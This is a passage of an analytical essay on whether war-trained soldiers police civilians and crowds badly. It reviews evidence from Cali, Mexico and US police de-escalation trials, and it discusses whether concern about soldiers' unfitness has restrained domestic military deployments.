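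*Post-9/11 War Deployments Increased Crime among Veterans* (Cesur, Sabia and Tekin, 2020) reached the opposite conclusion about crime. It used two national surveys, found that combat substantially raised the likelihood of violent crime, property crime and arrest, and suggested brain injury and post-traumatic stress as possible reasons. Surveys can pick up offences that never lead to prison, so both results could be partly right. But Bruhn and colleagues have the stronger design, because the men they compared differed mainly in the brigade the Army assigned them to.

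Neither study looked at police officers. An officer who fires too early may never be charged, so prison records would miss him. Police departments also screen applicants, and the veterans most damaged by war may never be hired.

### Army patrols in Cali

Studies of soldiers doing police work bear more directly on the question than studies of veterans who became police officers. The strongest such study was done in Cali, Colombia's third largest city, which had 46.7 homicides per 100,000 residents in 2018. The army already patrolled two of its most violent districts. For *Little evidence that military policing reduces crime or improves human security*, Blair and Weintraub (2023) worked with the city and the army to randomly choose which blocks to patrol. Of 1,255 blocks, 214 were assigned patrols and 275 served as controls. Most of the others bordered a patrolled block, so the researchers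 analysed them separately.

From 30 September to 18 November 2019, teams of six to eight heavily armed soldiers went out every weekday evening. Some were military police and others were special forces, who tended to have more field experience, including combat with guerrillas. They searched people for drugs and weapons, checked papers, set up roadblocks and detained suspects.

The patrols had almost no effect on crime while they lasted. In the six weeks afterwards, control blocks averaged 0.16 crimes each and patrolled blocks averaged 0.11 more, an increase of 69 percent, or about 24 crimes in all. But under a stricter statistical test that accounts for how close together the blocks were, a gap that large would appear about 14 percent of the time even if the patrols had no effect.

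The soldiers themselves behaved better than critics of using war-trained troops would predict. Blair and Weintraub asked 2,085 people in the two districts whether they had seen or heard of physical or verbal abuse. Ten reported abuse by soldiers and 72 reported abuse by police. Civilian monitors who rode with the patrols recorded one minor case of verbal abuse and no physical abuse.

The patrols may even have increased police abuse. Residents of patrolled blocks were 3.7 percentage points more likely to report it, though this result also weakens under the stricter test. Colombian soldiers can detain people but only police can arrest them, so the patrols may have created more opportunities for police abuse.

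Every block in the trial had some police presence, so the trial compared blocks that had both soldiers and police with blocks that had police alone. It cannot show how soldiers would have behaved if they had done the whole job, including arrests. The soldiers also knew that monitors were watching them, and they spent an average of only about 11 minutes on a block each time. Their good behaviour is encouraging, but these were easy conditions. A follow-up paper, Brown University's *Mano dura*, found that the patrols did a different kind of harm by reducing citizens' commitment to democracy and the rule of law.

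### Complaints against soldiers in Mexico

The Mexican results are much worse for soldiers. In December 2006 President Felipe Calderón gave the army the leading role in fighting drug gangs. The political scientists Flores-Macías and Zarkin counted 12,437 complaints to Mexico's national human rights commission between 2000 and 2016 that alleged serious abuse by federal security forces, such as torture, arbitrary detention or killing.

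The study compared each municipality where the army began policing with others that had the same record of deployments over the previous three years but no soldiers that year. It gave more weight to those with similar homicides, gang wars, population and earlier complaints. It then measured how much more complaints rose in the municipality with soldiers than in the others.

Complaints increased by 0.42 per 100,000 people in the first year of army policing, and by between 0.43 and 0.61 in each of the next three. The average without soldiers was 0.28, so these were increases of roughly 150 to 218 percent.

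Flores-Macías and Zarkin then checked whether people complain more whenever they see soldiers. They found no increase in complaints where the army had come to help after floods, fires and earthquakes. Complaints against the social security institute, a federal agency with no role in policing, did not rise either. So the increase they had found seems to have come from the soldiers' police work.

The complaint figures are still hard to interpret because the commission handles only complaints against federal bodies. If soldiers took over policing from a town's municipal police, some abuse could have moved from an agency the commission does not cover to one it does, and the figures would rise even if residents suffered no more than before. The complaints are also only allegations, but victims told human rights workers they were afraid to complain about soldiers, so the true number of abuses may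 be higher.

Another of their comparisons largely avoids the problem because it covers soldiers and federal police in the same operations. In nine states where the two forces worked together, the army received 35.7 serious complaints a year per 1,000 personnel and the federal police received 19. The army's rate was higher in every state except Chihuahua. Before the joint operations began, the police had the higher rate in all nine states.

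That is probably the best evidence here that soldiers do worse than police at the same work. But complaints against the police also rose in every state once the operations began, even though those officers had not been retrained as infantry. Something about the campaign itself seems to have made both forces more abusive.

Flores-Macías and Zarkin caution that their findings may not apply outside Mexico. Differences in deployment help explain the contrast with Cali. Soldiers there went out for seven weeks with civilians watching, while Mexico's fought gangs for years with little supervision.

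### The lethality index

Mexican researchers also judge how security forces shoot by the lethality index, which is the number of civilians killed in clashes with a force divided by the number wounded. Silva Forné, Pérez Correa and Gutiérrez Rivas (2017), in *Índice de letalidad 2008-2014*, expect a value of about one or less, because gunfire normally wounds more people than it kills. In the Vietnam War, for example, about four people were wounded for each one killed.

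According to the army's figures, its soldiers killed 540 civilians and wounded 67 in clashes between January 2013 and early April 2014. Dividing 540 by 67 gives an index of 8.1. At the Vietnam War's ratio of about four wounded for each death, 540 deaths would have come with about 2,160 wounded.

The low number of wounded is suspicious because soldiers who shoot only to stop a threat, and cease fire when it ends, should leave many survivors. An index of eight could mean that they kept firing at people who were already down, or killed prisoners.

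A high ratio of killed to wounded could also have more innocent causes. Wounded gunmen who escape are not counted, and rifles at close range kill more often than shell fragments do. The index is also unstable when few people are wounded. In the state of Zacatecas the army killed 58 people and wounded one, which gives an index of 58, but one more wounded person would have lowered it to 29. Silva Forné and colleagues therefore treat a high value as a warning, and say that only an investigation of each death can show whether it was unlawful. Gaussens and Jasso González, in *Militarization of Public Security and Violation of Human Rights in Mexico (2000-2020)*, go further and read rising lethality as a sign that many supposed gun battles were executions.

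On 30 June 2014, soldiers in Tlatlaya, west of Mexico City, reported a clash that left 22 civilians dead and one soldier wounded. State prosecutors called the exchange of fire proportionate. After a witness came forward, the national human rights commission concluded that soldiers had killed people unlawfully and altered the scene. The index, which divides civilians killed by civilians wounded, could not have settled this case because there were no wounded civilians.

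Campaigners have used the same ratio to compare soldiers with police. Data Cívica and Intersecta's *Militares son más letales que las policías* (2024) counted 4.4 people killed for each one wounded in clashes with the armed forces under President López Obrador, and 2.7 in clashes with the police. It also used a 2021 survey of prisoners, in which soldiers had used physical violence in 67.7 percent of arrests and civilian forces in 50.6 percent. These comparisons are unadjusted, and soldiers may face better-armed opponents.

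### Dangerous places and weak punishment

The index for the Mexican army rose from 1.6 in 2007 to 14.7 in 2012. Soldiers trained for war in both years, so their training probably does not explain the ninefold rise. The gangs may have become more dangerous, but Silva Forné and colleagues suspect that the army was learning it could kill with impunity. Civilian authorities generally did not investigate the deaths if soldiers said they had come under attack.

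The federal police followed the same pattern a little later. Their index was low until 2010, reached 20.2 in 2013, which was higher than the army's in any year of the study, and fell to 4.6 in 2014. Their rise above the army's level is strong evidence that weak accountability, a violent campaign or both can make a police force more violent even without a military background.

Research on Rio de Janeiro, which Silva Forné and colleagues also discuss, shows that the index can vary widely within one force, depending on where it works and whom it faces. The state's military police, who are police despite their name, had an index of 3.9 between 1993 and 1996. It reached eight or nine in the favelas, the city's poor hillside districts, and in clashes with black and mixed-race people. The officers had all had much the same training, but they may have met heavier fire in the favelas or cared less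 about the people who lived there.

Flores-Macías and Zarkin found that in Mexican towns where soldiers stayed for years, the excess of complaints shrank after about six years but never disappeared. They attribute the decline to pressure from human rights groups and to training that had begun to cover ordinary police situations such as detentions. This suggests that some of the harm came from inexperience and impunity, which governments can reduce.

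These findings don't rule out military training as a cause. In the nine Mexican states, soldiers and federal police worked in the same campaign and faced roughly the same dangers, yet soldiers drew nearly twice as many complaints. Training could explain that gap, but so could the army's greater protection from prosecution or a tendency to give soldiers the worst jobs within an operation. Combat experience has the least support as an explanation, since the best study of deployments found no clear effect on misconduct, and Dallas veterans who had never deployed also had higher odds of a shooting.

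### From crime patrols to crowds

A soldier on a crime patrol usually deals with a few people at a time, some of whom may have guns. At a march he faces hundreds, nearly all harmless, and his mistake can lead the men beside him to react. He also has to push people back, hold a line and judge when to leave them alone, and patrols give him little practice at these tasks. A good record on patrol is therefore weak evidence of how he would do at a march.

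Mass shootings by soldiers are also too rare to show up in most trials. In Cali, seven or eight teams a night made about 270 patrols over seven weeks. If one patrol in 1,000 ended in a mass shooting, there would still have been a 76 percent chance that none of these did. A government that sent soldiers to protests for ten years might see one.

The lethality index, the number of people killed divided by the number wounded, is not useful for judging shootings into crowds either. The four dead and nine wounded at Kent State give an index of 0.44. In Derry the index was about one, since the paratroopers killed about as many people as they injured. Both figures are within the range researchers regard as normal, because men who fire into a crowd wound many people.

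Other findings probably do apply to crowd control. Soldiers who expect no investigation have less reason to hold their fire, whether at a march or on a patrol. The results from Cali also bear on General Stone's advice in Detroit that police should go with every patrol and make the arrests. This may keep soldiers out of work they do badly, but it will not protect detainees if the police are the more abusive force.

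A fair test would compare injuries, arrests and rounds fired when soldiers and police handle similar protests. This is difficult because governments tend to send for soldiers when a protest has already become too violent for the police. The Cali trial came close to such a setting by accident, but it ended when protests broke out across Colombia and the army moved the soldiers from their patrols to other places.

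## Whether a warrior mindset can be trained out of people

Infantry soldiers can borrow shields from the police, but to control a crowd they also have to stop looking for an enemy in it. The best evidence on whether training can change that habit comes from American police, whose academies have often copied military boot camps. Since about 2012, reformers have tried to move officers from a warrior mindset, which centres on surviving a fight, to a guardian mindset, which centres on the public's trust. Nearly all the research covers police officers, so applying it to soldiers requires inference.

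### What the reformers object to

Sue Rahr was the elected sheriff of King County, Washington, before she took over the state's police academy in 2012. In *From Warriors to Guardians* (2015), she and Stephen Rice, a professor of criminal justice, argued that police officers should be guardians and saw no logical reason to train them like soldiers. They wrote that a soldier acts on a superior's orders, under rules his side settled before the battle, while a police officer usually works without a supervisor present and has to adapt as an incident unfolds.

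Soldiers on patrol, like police officers, have to judge what a stranger intends. But boot camp is still an odd preparation for police work, because it teaches people to obey orders without question, and most officers on the street have nobody there to give them orders.

Rahr and Rice also worried about what recruits learn from the way instructors treat them. Before 2012, recruits at the Washington academy had to stand to attention in silence whenever they met a member of staff, and on the first day instructors screamed at them for failing impossible drills. Rahr and Rice argued, mostly from experience, that recruits who learn that people with power may humiliate people without it will later treat suspects the same way. *A Longitudinal Study of the Effects of Academy Socialization on Police Integrity*, which followed 655 recruits at several American academies, gives this some support. By the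 end of training, the recruits saw misconduct and the code of silence as less serious problems than they had at the start. Unfair treatment by the organisation made the change larger, and ethics training made it smaller.

Seth Stoughton, a law professor and former police officer, puts more of the blame on fear. He objects to academies that teach the warrior mindset as a way to approach every part of the job, though he accepts it in the narrow sense of a determination to survive a fight for your life. Instructors play recordings of officers' last moments and tell recruits that the first rule of police work is to go home at the end of the shift. Materials at New Mexico's academy told recruits that the suspects they would meet had prepared themselves to react violently. One article for officers advised them to be courteous but to have a plan to kill everyone they met.

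Stoughton imagines a new officer with a warrior mindset whose chief tells him to make friends in the neighbourhood. The officer will probably approach someone carefully, ask for identification, check for a criminal record and perhaps ask to search the person, rather than just chat. If that person objects, the officer may take the objection as proof that he was right to be wary. Reicher and Stott described much the same process at the poll tax march, though there the police misread a whole crowd.

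Stoughton proposed two changes to training. The first is non-enforcement contacts, in which new officers must talk to residents and may not check their identification, write tickets or arrest anyone. He suggested setting aside a day a week for this, or a block of two weeks or more, near the start of field training and again near the end. The second is tactical restraint, which means avoiding risks that the job does not require. For example, an officer might wait for a colleague before making an arrest, or let a known suspect run and arrest him later.

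In his example from Denver, two people poured red paint over a police memorial during a protest. The chief told his officers not to arrest them on the spot, and police arrested them afterwards, away from the crowd, so the other protesters didn't see officers charge in. An infantry platoon could follow an order like that without learning any new skill, as long as its commander was willing to stand by while someone vandalised a monument.

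In 2015, President Obama's Task Force on 21st Century Policing, whose members included Rahr, called on police to adopt a guardian mindset. Bussey, Nix and colleagues (2026) say in *The Relationship between Warrior and Guardian Mindsets and Support for Police Reform* that the task force relied on an untested belief that officers with this mindset would be more open to reform.

### What the defenders get right

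Police academies should prepare recruits for violent attacks, because officers do face people who want to kill them. In *Principled Policing*, Stoughton cites FBI figures showing that attackers killed an average of almost 50 American officers a year between 2006 and 2015. From 2005 to 2014, people assaulted about 56,000 officers a year, injured more than a quarter of them, and used guns in roughly 2,200 of the assaults.

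Policing has become much less dangerous since the 1970s, however, when attackers killed almost 115 officers a year even though the country had fewer people and fewer police. Critics can argue that training has not caught up with this change, while trainers can reply that survival training is one reason the job became safer. The figures don't show which of them is right.

Many defenders of warrior training do not want officers to be warriors all the time. Police trainers such as Jim Glennon hold that an officer must be able both to act as a warrior and to set that role aside, and Stoughton strongly agrees. Glennon has written a book on communication, which Rahr and Rice quote with approval. Rahr's academy still taught recruits to fight, adding firearms training and making the scenarios for unarmed defence harder. Instructors still pushed recruits past their physical limits, but coached them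 instead of screaming. A mural of the Constitution replaced the weapons and other "tools of the trade" on display in the lobby, and recruits had to start a conversation with any member of staff they met.

The new courses on communication and behaviour took up only 38 of the academy's 720 hours, but instructors also worked the material into other classes and rewrote more than half of the mock scenarios to include it. One module came out of work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and was originally designed to teach Marine recruits to build rapport with strangers on peacekeeping missions in foreign villages. So the Marines, whom Rahr and Rice would class as warriors, had already seen a need for guardian skills.

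In autumn 2014, the academy began a five-year study of whether the new training changed recruits' attitudes and conduct. When Rahr and Rice published their paper the following April, they could describe what had changed at the academy but could not yet say whether the changes had worked.

### Whether the two mindsets exist

Training can replace a warrior mindset with a guardian one only if officers really hold such mindsets, and "warrior" and "guardian" might just be slogans. McLean, Wolfe and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Police Officers as Warriors or Guardians* by surveying patrol officers in Fayetteville, North Carolina, and Tucson, Arizona. They handed out questionnaires at roll call in spring 2017 and reached about 82 percent of the two cities' patrol officers.

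Officers rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much they agreed with each of a short list of statements. A typical warrior statement was that an officer's primary responsibility is to fight crime. Guardian statements were about things such as protecting residents' constitutional rights and having friendly contact with people when not enforcing the law.

The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of answers that tend to rise and fall together. The answers formed two related but distinct groups. If warriors and guardians were opposites, a single factor would have explained all the answers, and officers who agreed with the warrior statements would have disagreed with the guardian ones. But an officer could score high on both scales or low on both, which supports the trainers who say that one person can be a warrior and a guardian.

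*Testing the Invariance of Warrior and Guardian Orientations* (Henry, 2024), a master's thesis, reanalysed the same survey and reported a loading for each statement, which measures how closely the answers follow the factor, with 1 as a perfect match. The warrior loadings were all above 0.53 and the guardian loadings above 0.41. A loading of 0.53 means that the factor accounts for roughly 28 percent of the variation in answers to that statement, so the two mindsets are real but loose patterns. Bussey and colleagues found two factors again in three other departments, using six guardian statements and three warrior ones, though only 11 percent of the officers they contacted replied.

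A more serious weakness is that the warrior statements are mostly about fighting crime and enforcing the law, whereas Stoughton's complaint is about fear. An officer may think catching burglars is his main job without expecting every stranger to attack him. The scale may therefore miss the part of the warrior mindset that matters most in a crowd, and it would need new statements before anyone could use it on soldiers.

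To study how the mindsets relate to the use of force, McLean's team asked officers to imagine a call about a suspicious man outside a busy row of shops. The man is angry and swearing, and he keeps backing away after the officer orders him to stop. The officer does not know whether he is armed. Officers with stronger warrior views gave higher priority to physically controlling him and were more tolerant of misconduct involving force. Officers with stronger guardian views gave higher priority to talking to him.

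Henry's thesis complicates this a little. Officers with stronger guardian views placed more value on procedural justice, which means treating people fairly, hearing them out and explaining decisions, but warrior views were not clearly linked to it. If that is right, trainers might do better to strengthen guardian views than to suppress warrior ones. Henry also found no significant difference in these links between officers with and without military service. That does not show whether veterans are more warrior-like, but it fits the mixed findings on veteran officers.

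Warrior attitudes also appear in recruits, before years of dangerous patrols could have produced them. *Examining the Effect of Warrior and Guardian Mindsets* (2025), a study listed by the National Institute of Justice, found that among recruits from several American agencies, those with a warrior mindset viewed the use of force more favourably and those with a guardian mindset viewed it less favourably. The recruits may have brought these attitudes with them or picked them up at the academy. If they brought them, a department might change more by hiring different people than by retraining its current officers.

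All of these surveys measured attitudes only once, so they cannot show whether a mindset changes. McLean left that question for future research in Florida State University's *Warrior Vs. Guardian Policing* (2021). The surveys also don't show what officers do when a real man backs away from them.

### A trial that changed attitudes but not force

The Fayetteville and Tucson survey was the first step in an experiment. McLean, Wolfe and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized controlled trial of social interaction police training*, tested a police course called Tact, Tactics, and Trust, or T3. The course grew out of DARPA's "Good Stranger" programme, which tried to improve the social skills of American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan.

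CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of programme evaluations, describes how the course worked. Officers watched videos of real encounters between police and the public, often from body cameras. The video stopped at a decision point, and the officers had a short time to write down what their priorities would be. They then discussed their answers for about five minutes before the video resumed. Their trainers, who were colleagues from the same department, steered the discussion towards respect, self-control and delaying physical contact until safety required it.

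The researchers randomly assigned 224 patrol officers to take the course and 227 to go without it. The longer version took about 23 hours over six months and included an introduction, 13 video exercises of about 45 minutes each, a refresher and a final eight-hour session. The shorter version took about ten hours over three months.

Afterwards, the trained officers placed more importance on fair communication with the man in the imaginary call. They did not differ significantly from the others in how much they valued self-control or physical control. Official reports showed no significant effect of the training on how often officers used force in either city. CrimeSolutions rated the programme "Ineffective".

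Even the improvement in attitudes is uncertain. About half of the trained officers had dropped out by the final survey, leaving 114, compared with about 14 percent of the untrained group. If officers who disliked the course were more likely to drop out, the results would overstate its effect. The gain in fair communication appeared in Fayetteville but not in Tucson. Officers on the longer version of the course did give less priority to physical control, as the designers wanted, but the researchers compared so many subgroups that one or two good results could easily be due to chance.

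The finding on force has limits too. Fayetteville officers had only 119 reportable uses of force in almost three years, so the researchers could have missed a modest improvement there. Tucson had 1,024, which makes a large effect unlikely. The researchers also assigned officers to the course individually, so a trained officer might work with untrained colleagues, whose habits may have influenced him more than the course did.

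### Trials that reduced force

A different course, Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT), had better results in Louisville, Kentucky. It came from the Police Executive Research Forum, an organisation of police leaders. The course teaches officers how to deal with people who have no gun but are behaving erratically, for example because of mental illness or drugs. Officers learn to recognise a crisis and listen to the person. They also learn to keep their distance, take their time and cover one another as a team, so that nobody has to rush in.

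The department trained 1,049 officers between February and November 2019, each for two eight-hour days. Researchers put the nine patrol divisions into three groups and randomized the order in which the groups were trained, so they could compare trained divisions with those still waiting. According to CrimeSolutions' *Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) De-escalation Training*, the number of people against whom officers used force fell by about 28 percent. Injuries to members of the public fell by 26 percent and injuries to officers by 36 percent. Engel, Corsaro and colleagues (2020), who ran the trial, called it the first known study to show that de-escalation training had changed what officers do.

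Louisville officers used force against 458 people in 2018. A fall of 28 percent from that level would mean about 130 fewer people a year. NCJA, an association of American criminal justice agencies, noted in its summary that the fall was larger than the change in arrests over the same period. Meeting fewer suspects therefore does not fully explain it. Injuries to officers also fell, which is evidence against the fear that patience gets police hurt.

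The design is good but has weaknesses. The researchers randomised only three groups, so an unrelated improvement in one of them could have distorted the result. After November 2019 every division had taken the course, leaving no untrained ones for comparison. The data ended in April 2020, when the pandemic had begun to change police work everywhere. The figures also came from the department's own reports.

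Indianapolis then repeated the experiment with a shorter course. *Evaluation of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) Training* (2025) covers 1,563 officers in six districts who took a single eight-hour version. The number of people subjected to force fell by 19.6 percent and the number injured by 25.2 percent, again more than changes in arrests could explain. Injuries to officers did not rise significantly. The National Policing Institute's *Building the Evidence Base on De-escalation Training for Law Enforcement* calls this the first replication of the Louisville study. Similar results in two cities make chance a much less likely explanation.

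In Indianapolis, police used less force after the ICAT course, even though many of the immediate improvements in officers' attitudes later shrank. In the T3 trial, attitudes improved but use of force stayed the same. The studies measured different attitudes, so the comparison calls for some caution, but they suggest that a department may not need to change how officers see themselves to reduce how often they hurt people. ICAT taught officers to do things like step back and wait for a colleague, which even those committed to a warrior mindset can do.

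ICAT may also have succeeded because Louisville trained whole divisions, so officers sat in class with colleagues and often a supervisor. In Indianapolis, support from supervisors and colleagues was a key predictor of whether officers kept using the skills, though the department did little to reinforce the training. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

Other evaluations are less encouraging. The research organisation CNA (2024), which published an evaluation of a de-escalation course in Tempe, Arizona, calls the evidence for such training "both limited and mixed". A federally backed course for police instructors improved everything its evaluators measured except attitudes to the use of force, according to Police and Security News' *Evaluation of Applied De-escalation Tactics Train-the-Trainer Program* (2024). In *Does De-Escalation Training Actually Reduce Police Use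 of Force*, Nix summarises a newer experiment in which training made officers better communicators, but warns that the path from better communication to less force is longer and more complicated.

Officers' willingness to learn may also matter. Bussey and colleagues found that officers with stronger guardian views thought training more important, while those with stronger warrior views were less supportive of reforms. A voluntary course would therefore probably attract the officers who need it least. Louisville avoided this by making the course compulsory.

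### What carries over to soldiers

If ICAT training affected soldiers as it did police, soldiers who would otherwise have used force on 100 people might use it on 72 to 80. That reduction would justify a two-day course, but most of the problem would remain. The trials also counted mainly ordinary police force, such as wrestling someone to the ground, so they provide very little evidence about whether a course would stop a frightened platoon from opening fire.

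The classes take only 8 to 23 hours a person, but Louisville needed more than nine months to train everyone because its officers had to keep policing the city. Each hour would probably achieve less with soldiers, since most infantrymen would first have to learn how to make an arrest and talk to a drunk, which the Louisville officers already knew.

Nobody knows how long the benefit lasts. The Louisville researchers followed each division for only 8 to 12 months, and the fading attitudes in Indianapolis suggest it may not last. Police officers can at least practise what they learned on every shift, but soldiers who have gone back to training for war cannot.

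A soldier also cannot give up the warrior mindset, because his main job requires it. Rahr could take down the skull-and-crossbones posters at her academy, but an infantry school that stopped teaching aggression would be failing its soldiers. The survey finding that officers can hold both mindsets offers some hope, but agreeing with both sets of statements is easy and does not predict which mindset someone will act on when a man in a crowd reaches into his coat.

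Soldiers have one advantage over police in that they work in formed units with a sergeant a few feet away, whereas a patrol officer is often alone. If supervision preserves the skills, a platoon whose leaders believe in restraint might retain them better than a police department does. Leaders who don't believe in restraint could undo the training, as the Michigan Guard's commanders nearly undid Throckmorton's order to unload weapons.

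The largest gap is that ICAT was designed for several officers dealing with one person in distress, with time and room to step back. A line of soldiers facing 500 marchers may have neither, and they cannot hold a conversation with all of them. Tactical restraint is the part of the training most likely to carry over to crowd control, since a commander can order a line to stand further back, or to leave a vandal for the police to arrest the next day, whatever the soldiers think of the crowd.

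## Whether unfitness has kept governments from using soldiers at home

On 2 July 2020 General Joseph Lengyel, the head of the National Guard, said that police should handle civil unrest and that soldiers should do "as little of it as we can". In the Brookings Institution's *The National Guard in the Era of COVID-19* (2020), the transcript of a public talk, he called it the Guard's most difficult mission at home. But only a month earlier, guardsmen had been deployed for unrest in 33 states. Roughly 41,500 were on duty at the peak, according to Air Force Magazine.

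Soldiers policed badly in Derry and Compton, but that does not show that governments avoid using soldiers at home for this reason. Better evidence would be cases where a leader was free to send troops and wanted to, but didn't because he expected them to do the job badly, and such cases are hard to find.

### Where the argument comes from

In 1973 armed Native American activists occupied Wounded Knee, a village on a reservation in South Dakota, and federal agents sealed it off for about ten weeks. Residents of the reservation later sued officials and officers, claiming that soldiers had helped maintain an armed perimeter around the village in breach of the Posse Comitatus Act. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the claim go ahead in *Bissonette v. Haig* (1985). Judge Arnold wrote that soldiers who enforce civil law have power over people's constitutional rights but are "not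 trained to uphold these rights". He also thought their presence might discourage people from speaking or voting, and could make a place feel like occupied territory.

Arnold feared military rule more than soldiers' lack of training. The full court reheard the case and agreed with him by only five votes to four. The government then asked the Supreme Court to step in, arguing in the Solicitor General's *Alexander Haig, et al., Petitioners v. Gladys Bissonette, et al* (1986) that the judges had confused the reasonableness of a search with the identity of the searchers. By this argument, a soldier who behaves reasonably does not violate anyone's rights merely by being a soldier. The Supreme Court lacked a quorum, so the decision stood. Arnold explained why the law should keep soldiers out of police work, but he offered no evidence that a president had ever kept them out because of their training.

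Lawrence Korb, an assistant defense secretary under Ronald Reagan, said that soldiers learn to "vaporize, not Mirandize". To Mirandize suspects is to tell them their rights, such as the right to silence, as American police must do before questioning anyone in custody. Charles Dunlap, an Air Force lawyer, worried more about what police work would do to the armed forces. He wrote about this in *The Origins of the American Military Coup of 2012* (1992) and *The Police-ization of the Military* (1999). In the 1992 paper, he imagined a letter from a retired officer awaiting execution for opposing a coup, which the officer blames partly on politicians who kept giving the armed forces civilian jobs.

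Some writers claim that unfitness has held governments back. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says in a summary of Gene Healy's 2003 paper *Deployed in the USA* that soldiers learn to kill while police learn to respect rights, and that this "explains why Americans have long resisted" using armies at home. The campaign group Protect Democracy draws the same contrast in *The dangers of military intervention in civilian law enforcement* (2026), but traces the American tradition of resistance to the British army's heavy-handed conduct in the colonies.

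The historical record suggests that people opposed using soldiers at home more from fear of tyranny than from a low opinion of soldiers' skills. The Declaration of Independence complained that the king had kept armies among the colonists without their legislatures' consent and had tried to put the military above civil power. The Southern politicians who wanted the Posse Comitatus Act in 1878 objected to federal soldiers because the soldiers were effective. As the Solicitor General told the Supreme Court, the soldiers had been upholding the laws of governments these politicians hated and influencing elections.

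Unfitness also cannot explain why presidents used troops much more in some periods than in others, because soldiers trained for war in every period. In 1899 the Army broke a miners' strike in Coeur d'Alene, Idaho, by arresting every adult man in the area and jailing the men for weeks without charge, according to the Cato Institute's *Militarization of the Home Front*. *Warrior Cops* (Weber 1999) lists later deployments to enforce school desegregation in Little Rock in 1957 and in Oxford, Mississippi, in 1962. Unfitness might still have made every president a little slower to send troops.

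Unfitness could restrain governments in four ways. Leaders may fear a scandal, officers may advise against the mission, preparation may take too long, or domestic duty may leave troops less ready for war.

### Fear of a scandal

A commentary in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, describes a hypothetical case in which a pistol bullet passes through a boy on the Mexican border and hits another person. Protests then spread, and American leaders must either keep troops there and raise tensions or withdraw them and appear to admit defeat. A leader who can foresee that choice has a reason not to send the troops.

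In 1997 a Marine anti-drug patrol was hiding in the brush near Redford, Texas, when 18-year-old Esequiel Hernandez came by with his family's goats and a .22 rifle. After some shooting, the Marines followed him for 20 minutes without identifying themselves. When he raised his rifle again, one of them killed him. An internal Pentagon investigation, which the Cato Institute quotes, found that the Marines were ill prepared to meet civilians because their training had instilled "an aggressive spirit while teaching basic combat skills". The journalist Talvi quotes a researcher who said the Marines were supposed to avoid civilians altogether.

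The government paid Hernandez's family $1.9 million. The Pentagon suspended armed patrols of this kind that summer, and later required the defense secretary to approve any new ones. This is probably the clearest case of unfitness limiting the use of soldiers at home. Congress had encouraged the military to help in the drug war and the Marines were willing to go, but the policy changed after a death that the Pentagon's own investigators linked to combat training.

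The Pentagon gave up only hidden patrols by small teams near the border, though. It still took on other domestic missions, and in 2002 it sent some 1,600 guardsmen to the Canadian and Mexican borders for six months.

A leader's fear of scandal depends on what voters will tolerate. In the summer of 2020, the political scientists Lindsay Cohn, Jessica Blankshain and Danielle Lupton asked Americans to each rate three imaginary government responses to a protest, a hurricane, a car bomb threat or an epidemic. They randomly varied who responded, whether the responders were armed, and whether they kept order or just delivered supplies. According to Cohn's summary in Lawfare, people approved of the military significantly less than of the police for protests, even when the protest was about police brutality. People also doubted that using soldiers this way was appropriate or would work, according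 to a passage from the published study quoted by Protect Democracy (2026).

That should worry a president who wants to send troops, but some of the other results are less discouraging. People generally preferred unarmed help to armed soldiers keeping order, but not at a Black Lives Matter protest, which was the most likely setting for crowd control that summer. Republicans were more willing than Democrats to support using the Guard or the military, so a Republican president might lose few of his own voters. The method also measures only which responses people prefer, not how many votes a president would lose by sending soldiers.

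The current deployment in Washington suggests that scandal does little to restrain the domestic use of soldiers. Police have arrested two guardsmen, one for pulling a gun on another guardsman and one for carrying an unauthorised firearm, and a third was shot while trying to break up a fight, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. On 29 October 2026, amid these incidents, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth approved more patrols and allowed troops to carry rifles on some operations. None of the incidents involved soldiers killing a bystander, which might have had more effect.

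### Advice from officers

Officers have often argued against domestic missions. Lengyel's reasons in 2020 concerned both ability and willingness. He thought the work was hard and promised more training in calming people down, and he pointed out that guardsmen in riot gear often had relatives on the other side of the line. He was relieved about how the summer had gone, because "so many bad things could have happened".

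In the same talk, Lengyel also promoted the Guard's versatility. He described infantry officers running food banks, which nobody had trained them to do, and said his people could do any task the country needed. A president who heard the whole talk could easily have concluded that guardsmen would learn crowd control too. Lengyel's nominated successor, Daniel Hokanson, told senators that June that he expected "a larger role" for the Guard in supporting civil authorities at home, according to AUSA's *Hokanson*.

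The sharpest recent dispute began on 1 June 2020, when President Trump threatened to send active-duty troops into cities that failed to stop the unrest after a Minneapolis policeman killed George Floyd. The Pentagon moved about 1,600 soldiers, including paratroopers, to bases near Washington. Two days after Trump's threat, Mark Esper, then the defense secretary, said publicly that he did not support using the Insurrection Act. He thought active-duty troops should do law enforcement only as a last resort, that the situation was not that dire, and that the National Guard was best suited to helping the police. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reminded commanders that Americans had a right to assemble peacefully. James Mattis, a former defense secretary, warned that using troops this way would damage the bond between the armed forces and the public.

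These are mostly arguments about law, necessity and trust. Only Esper's remark about the Guard concerns fitness, and he did not claim that regulars would shoot the wrong people. He also ranked the Guard above regulars, although in Detroit the paratroopers had fired far less than the Guard. Cohn notes that regulars may also have better fire discipline than some police. She attributes officers' dislike of domestic missions mainly to the damage to morale and cohesion, and to the inner conflict soldiers feel when facing their own citizens.

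Trump did not invoke the Insurrection Act, and the regulars went home. The advice may have been the reason, but thousands of guardsmen and federal agents were already in Washington and the worst of the disorder soon passed, so he may not have needed the regulars anyway.

Advice probably made a difference at Wounded Knee. The FBI wanted about 2,000 soldiers to end the occupation. The Pentagon sent Colonel Volney Warner, an airborne officer, to assess the situation, and he advised against using them. The Army provided equipment, surveillance flights and advice but did not storm the village. The residents still named Warner as a defendant in their lawsuit.

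Officers' advice did not keep the military out of the drug war. Newsweek reported in 1992 that the Pentagon had resisted the mission for decades, on the grounds that soldiers should fight threats to the country and police should fight crime. Congress still expanded the military's role throughout the 1980s. Advice based on soldiers' unfitness also restrains a president only while he keeps people who are prepared to give it. Trump dismissed Esper in November 2020, and in February 2025 he dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, while Hegseth moved to replace the services' top lawyers.

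### Preparation and readiness for war

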